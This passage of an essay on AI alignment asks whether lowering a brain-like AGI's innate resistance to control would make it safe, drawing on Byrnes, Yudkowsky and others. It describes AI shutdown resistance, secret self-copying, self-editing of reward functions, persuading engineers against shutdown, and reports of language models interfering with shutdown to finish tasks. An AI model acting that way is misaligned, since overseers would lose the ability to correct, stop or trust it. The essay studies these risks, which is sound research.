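The same thing would happen with reactance. In the example of Ruth and Omar, suppose a breeder chose parents who scored 4 on all four basic traits, for a total reactance of 4 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 32. Their children would also average 32, below the usual 50. The children's dislike of being pushed would be weaker, but they would also be calmer, less argumentative and more anxious for approval. A breeder who wanted to reduce only the dislike of being pushed would have changed three other traits by as much. The breeder's equation gives the change in total reactance but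 not the traits that produced it.

Medicine has an example of adjusting a known innate setting. A few children are born without working leptin, a hormone that tells the brain how much fat the body has stored. They are hungry almost all the time and become severely obese. Daily leptin injections greatly reduce their appetite. Doctors know what is missing, can replace it, and can check that hunger changes as expected. Even this setting affects more than hunger, because leptin also helps start puberty and supports the immune system.

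Nobody has found anything like leptin for reactance. Heritability studies alone can't identify such a mechanism, and breeding experiments would at most confirm that something in the animals can change. To find one, researchers would have to identify a circuit that makes being controlled unpleasant, weaken it in an animal, and check whether the animal resists less while its fear, appetite and curiosity stay the same.

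A successful test within the normal range would not show what happens at extreme settings. Byrnes warns that relationships that are nearly linear among ordinary people can stop being linear at the edges of the human range and beyond it. People with a fairly weak dislike of being controlled may be easy-going colleagues, but a person with no such dislike, or an AI whose programmers had removed it, would not necessarily be even more easy-going. Such a person might obey whoever gave the latest order, including a thief who asked for the office keys.

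## Whether designers of a brain-like AGI could set resistance to control low

Programmers would have a big advantage over fox breeders because they could change one line of a brain-like AGI's reward function without changing the others. Premise 4 then depends on whether one of those lines could make being controlled unpleasant, and on what else changing that line would affect. Premise 5 depends on whether the AGI would have other reasons to resist control.

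### Copying human drives and editing them

Byrnes sees two broad ways to make a brain-like AGI safe. In what he calls the controlled-AGI path, programmers decide what the AGI should try to do, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and build it to want that. In the social-instinct path, they figure out how the innate drives behind human compassion and morality work, change the ones they don't like, and install the result in the AGI. The AGI then develops its own goals from these drives and its experience, roughly as a child does. Byrnes recommends research on both paths but is more hopeful about the social-instinct path, partly because humans already show that such drives can sometimes produce kindness.

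The argument about reactance belongs to the social-instinct path because it starts with a human drive and lowers it. Byrnes supports the general idea, since he thinks human social instincts are at least partly modular, with one circuit behind compassion for friends and another behind spite and picking fights. Programmers could weaken the spite circuit, perhaps to zero, and strengthen compassion beyond the human range. He expects side effects, though he thinks there may be ways around them, and calls the situation "a bit of a mess". He adds that other good and bad drives may be "profoundly inextricable".

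*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes four of these drives in more detail. Which one is active in a person depends on whether their brain treats someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: it is pleasant when a friend is happy. | Approval: it is pleasant when a friend thinks well of one. |
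| Enemy | Schadenfreude: it is pleasant when an enemy suffers. | Provocation: it is pleasant to annoy an enemy. |

Byrnes suspects that different cells in the hypothalamus handle friends and enemies. If so, programmers could remove the drives in the bottom row by making the AGI treat everyone as a friend. He thinks the same circuit produces both drives within a row, in different situations, so those would be harder to separate.

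Even removing spite might damage compassion. In Byrnes's model, compassion involves briefly simulating what somebody else feels, and an AGI that had never felt spite might simulate spiteful people badly. He suggests that designers may have to keep spite at a very low level, or use it only during training. One reader of the post doubted that spite and compassion can be separated at all, and suspected that whatever leads a system to form alliances also leads it to form rivalries. Neither view has much evidence yet. Byrnes's circuits are hypotheses about the human brain, and nobody has a brain-like AGI to test them on.

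### No known drive for autonomy

Byrnes includes "teenage rebellion" among the instincts that designers would probably want to leave out. This is the closest he comes to discussing reactance, but he doesn't propose a circuit for it or discuss what else would change without it. Rebellion could also come from drives other than a dislike of being controlled. A boy may defy his parents because he enjoys annoying them or wants to impress his friends.

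The July 2026 post's list of other social drives that probably have their own circuits includes play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to make others afraid, but not a drive for autonomy. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes attributes dominance-seeking mainly to a separate drive that he has mostly not studied. That drive might explain some resistance to control, but people can want autonomy without wanting to dominate others.

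Two other sources come a little closer to the question. *Creating Complex Goals*, a forum post about how goals develop, includes a sense of autonomy among the psychological needs that infants probably have. Jacob Cannell, in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), derives many human motives, even fun, from a general drive for empowerment, which is roughly the ability to influence one's own future. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction, love and altruism. If Cannell is right, premise 4 is doubtful, because lowering the desire for control would also lower much of what makes an agent curious and capable.

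Nobody seems to have proposed finding a drive for autonomy in humans and setting it low in an AGI. However, Byrnes holds a view close to premise 3. He believes people's personalities differ because their innate drives and reflexes have different strengths, and in the July post he names this as his next project. He acknowledges that the detailed understanding it requires doesn't exist yet. A reader warned him that he might be starting almost from scratch, because so little research connects personality to genes or the brain.

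The project could also reveal that a different setting matters. Ruth may resist orders because she cares unusually little about her manager's approval. Designers would then have to raise an AGI's desire for approval, instead of lowering some other drive, to make it less like her.

### Rebellion doesn't appear by itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a simpler reason to doubt that a reactance setting would be useful. Criticising the idea that an AI raised by a loving family would turn out kind, he argued that children respond to their parents as they do because evolution built those responses into them. A person who has low status or feels cheated may come to hate those responsible and plot against them, but he argued that an AI would do this only if somebody programmed it to. He asked whether programmers were really going to write the code for "sullen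 teenager AIs" line by line.

On this view, an AGI has no reactance unless its designers add it. Designers who copy the whole set of human social drives might add it by accident, and only they would need to reduce it.

Yudkowsky's reasoning applies equally to kindness, though. An AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips will still want only that after a loving upbringing. Upbringing alone would not make it deferential either. Byrnes's *6 reasons* argues that people go along with others' wishes largely because of the approval drive, which also makes them proud of being considerate when nobody is watching. An AGI trained by reward and punishment would lack this drive unless programmers wrote it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Daniel may have obeyed the lunch rule partly because he likes people to think well of him. Designers who copied his low reactance but not his wish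 for approval would leave out much of what makes him cooperative.

Giving an AGI a wish for approval could bring reactance back in another form, because the AGI would tend to adopt the values of whoever it admired. If it watched thousands of films in which the hero defies authority, it might become proud of defying authority, even though nothing in its reward function referred to control. Byrnes thinks programmers, unlike a teenager's parents, could choose whom the AGI admires. But he says they would have little control over which of that person's preferences the AGI focused on.

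### Why an AGI without reactance might resist anyway

Agents with very different final goals often pursue the same intermediate ones. Someone hoping to open a bakery and someone hoping to fund a revolution both need money. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, and staying switched on is one of their main examples.

Suppose an AGI wants as few people as possible to have malaria in twenty years. It expects to prevent more cases if it keeps working, so by its own standards a shutdown is bad. A change to its goals is also bad, because if engineers made it care about chess instead, more people would get malaria. The AGI can reach both conclusions without resenting anyone. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks whether a smart AI would let its developer change its goals if it found a way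 to prevent this, and answers "No, not by default".

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises a broader claim, which others have tried to prove mathematically, that agents with almost any goal would have reason to seek power. His criticism is a serious objection to predictions that AGIs in general will try to disempower humanity. But the malaria example requires only that the AGI care a lot about the distant future, expect to do more good by its own standards if it stays on, and see a way to stay on.

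Tests on existing language models suggest that resistance to shutdown can occur without anything like reactance. In the discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a researcher describes models that sometimes interfered with a shutdown in order to finish a task. When the instructions said that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, the resistance disappeared. Given such an order, a reactant person would be more likely to do the opposite, as many of the Duke students did. The models behaved as if they cared about the task and had no objection to orders. This is weak evidence about a brain-like AGI, which would learn differently, but it fits the distinction between the two causes of resistance.

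### One shutdown request, four AGIs

Suppose a laboratory has four brain-like AGIs working on malaria and asks each to shut down so that engineers can change its goals. Two have a strong drive to resist control, and the other two have none. Within each pair, one cares a lot about how many people will have malaria in twenty years, and the other cares mostly about doing today's work properly.

As a simple model, say that an AGI resists if

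*R* + *pG* > *C*.

*R* is the reward an AGI gets from the act of resisting, *G* is how much more of its goal it expects to achieve by staying on, *p* is the chance that resisting will work, and *C* is what it loses by trying, such as trust. Let *R* be 5 for the reactant AGIs and 0 for the others. Let *G* be 100 for a strong long-term goal and 2 for a weak one, and let *C* be 4. Let *p* be 2% in a well-guarded laboratory and 50% once the AGIs have access to the internet. The table gives *R* + *pG* − *C*, and the AGI resists if the result is positive.

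| Reactance | Long-term goal | In the laboratory | With internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 | 5 + 50 − 4 = 51 |
| High | Weak | 5 + 0.04 − 4 = 1.04 | 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 |
| Zero | Strong | 0 + 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 + 50 − 4 = 46 |
| Zero | Weak | 0 + 0.04 − 4 = −3.96 | 0 + 1 − 4 = −3 |

In the laboratory, both reactant AGIs resist and the other two comply. Engineers who tested premise 5 there would conclude that it was true and that setting reactance to zero had solved their problem. With internet access, however, the AGI with a strong goal but no reactance resists almost as strongly as the AGI with both. It complied in the laboratory only because resisting would probably have failed. With these numbers, it has reason to resist whenever the chance of success is above 4%.

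The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real danger in the plan. Reactance produces resistance even when resisting cannot succeed, so engineers would see it early. If they removed reactance but left the long-term goal alone, they could lose that warning and keep the more dangerous cause of resistance.

The AGIs would also resist in different ways. The one with high reactance and a weak goal objects to being ordered, so it might object just as much to an order to keep running, but shut down willingly if someone only mentioned that it could. The one with zero reactance and a strong goal doesn't care how the engineers phrase the request. It might agree to shut down but secretly copy itself to another computer first. An AI can also avoid a shutdown by persuading people that they don't want one, as Byrnes (2026) notes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up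 ontology)*.

Only the AGI with neither reactance nor a strong long-term goal complies both times. Premise 5 is therefore true in a narrow sense. Lowering reactance always reduces total resistance, but it may not change what an AGI with ambitious goals does.

### Weaker goals and other remedies

Designers could try to weaken the long-term goal instead. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that people don't need to build AIs whose long-term goals would be safe even if the AIs pursued them extremely hard. An AI can do a lot of useful work while caring mainly about the task in front of it. Robert Wiblin describes a more radical proposal from another researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for an AGI that has no views about how the world should be, defers completely to its operators and doesn't care whether they shut it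 down. According to Wiblin, no AI company is working on this.

Byrnes thinks the AGI must care about the future to some extent, or it won't concentrate on what matters. If it cares too much, it will try to escape and take charge. He tentatively expects that a workable middle level exists, because some people seem to have one. Finding that level would require adjusting the strength of a goal, which a reactance setting doesn't affect.

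One of Byrnes's readers suggested making the AGI averse to risk, an idea from William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Suppose that the value an AGI places on having *x* dollars is

*u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/100).

Five hundred dollars is then worth about 0.993, and all the money in the world is worth at most 1. If the AGI would get nothing after a failed rebellion, it should prefer a certain $500 to any rebellion with less than a 99.3% chance of success, so people could buy its cooperation very cheaply.

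Byrnes replied that the offer works only while people control what the AGI can get. An AGI free to run businesses around the world could earn its own $500, or take it, at almost no risk. He also argued that a strong preference for safe rewards could make its advice worse, since pleasing advice would earn the money more reliably than honest advice that people might reject. The reader conceded this flaw, but still thought the plan could work if people let such AIs act for them instead of judging each piece of advice. That seems to give up much of the control the plan was meant to preserve.

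Another remedy is to make the AGI want people to stay in charge. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes describes an AGI that wants paperclips but also judges each plan by how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control", and chooses a plan that does well on both counts. In the four-AGI example, this would add a further penalty for resisting. The penalty would have to be more than 46 to make the AGI with zero reactance and a strong goal accept a shutdown once it had internet access.

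The idea has to cover the whole plan, because an AGI that cared only about whether people ended up in control could seize power now and give it back in fifty years. The idea also has to include some way to tell good advice from manipulation, and Byrnes found no definition he could use. People usually call it manipulation when somebody else's will, instead of their own, is the real source of their actions. He argues that this depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's choices have no earlier causes. An AGI that understood people very well would see causes behind all their choices, including the ones they considered most their own.

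### From the reward function to what the AGI wants

Even if designers know what they want, a number in the reward function doesn't directly set the strength of a motive. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that punishing an AI for lying is in practice the same as punishing it for getting caught, because programmers can only punish the lies they detect. A penalty for resisting shutdown would have the same problem, since the AGI could learn to resist only when nobody would notice.

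Byrnes thinks human social drives partly avoid this problem because they respond to thoughts as well as behaviour. Someone can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody will ever discover. An AGI would need a reward function that responds to some of its thoughts, and few existing AI systems have one.

Learned motives can also oppose the rewards that produced them. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they know they would enjoy it and want more. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward functions. An AGI with access to its own code could do this much more easily. It might raise a low reactance setting if it decided that the setting made it too easy to exploit. If it had a strong goal, it might also remove any penalty for resisting.

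Interest in these problems is growing, although Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will typically spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, by a researcher who has studied the brain's training signals since 2016, praises Byrnes's account of how the brain trains itself. But a reader replying to *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that no single reward looks stable if a very capable system optimises it hard enough. Designers would also have to get the training environment and outside constraints right, and find ways to inspect the AGI's thinking. If this is correct, setting resistance to control low could at best be one part of a safe design.

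### What people with low reactance can't tell us

Byrnes says designers of a brain-like AGI can't simply study easy-going people and expect it to behave similarly, because it will differ from all humans in at least some ways. It probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community. It might have ten times as many artificial neurons as a brain could hold, and it might run a thousand times as fast, and so get twenty years of experience in a week. To predict its behaviour, designers would need to understand how innate drives and experience combine to produce adult motives, which nobody does yet.

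A setting of zero would take the AGI even further from the evidence, since there may be no people without any reactance.

People also live among others who are about as powerful as they are. If Daniel skipped the official lunch hour, his manager would notice, and the participants in Burger's obedience experiment had an experimenter watching them. An AGI might be far more capable than anyone supervising it, and Byrnes was unsure for a long time whether decent behaviour would survive such an imbalance. One reason for pessimism is that people may be honest partly because they can imagine getting caught, while a superhuman AGI could make plans with almost no chance of being caught.

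On the other hand, people take pride in their honesty even in private. Byrnes worries about lies that the other person wouldn't much mind, but annoying people hardly bothers him when he is confident that he is right. He also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. He concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only under the right conditions. Lee is weak evidence for this because he is only one politician and had less than absolute power.

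Training has similar limits. Parents can often shape how a child behaves at home, but different habits may suit the child better after years in another city. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after it left the laboratory. If it had learned only that accepting shutdowns went well in the laboratory, it could later learn that avoiding them worked better elsewhere. Byrnes still thinks early training matters, partly because an AGI might do something irreversible before its later experience had much effect.

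### An AGI that keeps objecting

In people, low reactance usually goes with agreeableness and conformity, which designers might not want in an AGI. An employee who follows a rule about lunch without complaint may also say nothing when his manager is about to lose the company's biggest customer.

Byrnes's July 2026 proposal calls for nearly the opposite, a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". He imagines that one group has built a brain-like AGI, that others will do so within a year or two, and that any of them might then create a superintelligence that kills everyone. The AGI would have read-only access to books and websites. Its job would be to work out how people could protect themselves and to tell them, even if they didn't want to hear it.

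He prefers this to an AGI that wants to be a helpful assistant. An assistant that wants immediate approval will flatter people, and one that wants their approval in the long run may brainwash them. Even an assistant that takes pride in being helpful would be tempted to flatter, because most people don't find it helpful to be argued with after they have suggested agreeing to disagree.

Byrnes's alternative would start with an AGI that finds confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful. This should lead it to admire people who explain things clearly, as a wine lover comes to admire connoisseurs. The approval drive would then make the AGI proud of explaining things clearly itself. He thinks this is more promising than having it learn honesty by trying to please someone, since seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. Still, he writes of the whole plan, "I hate it and expect it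 to fail", and favours it only because the other plans he can think of seem even worse.

A disagreeable AGI could in principle accept being overruled. The results for the Portuguese pupils suggested that arguing and disobeying are partly separate in people. Designers would want an AGI that tells the engineers why it thinks a shutdown is a mistake and then lets them go ahead. A single reactance setting might not allow this, because turning it down could reduce the arguing along with the disobedience.

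Even an AGI that only argued could be hard to control. Byrnes thinks it would have to care whether people understood it, or its explanations would be useless. If it also believed that shutting it down would be a disaster, it would have a strong reason to talk the engineers out of doing so. It might be right, but it might also be persuasive enough to convince them when it was wrong. The engineers would then choose to keep it running, without the AGI disobeying any order.
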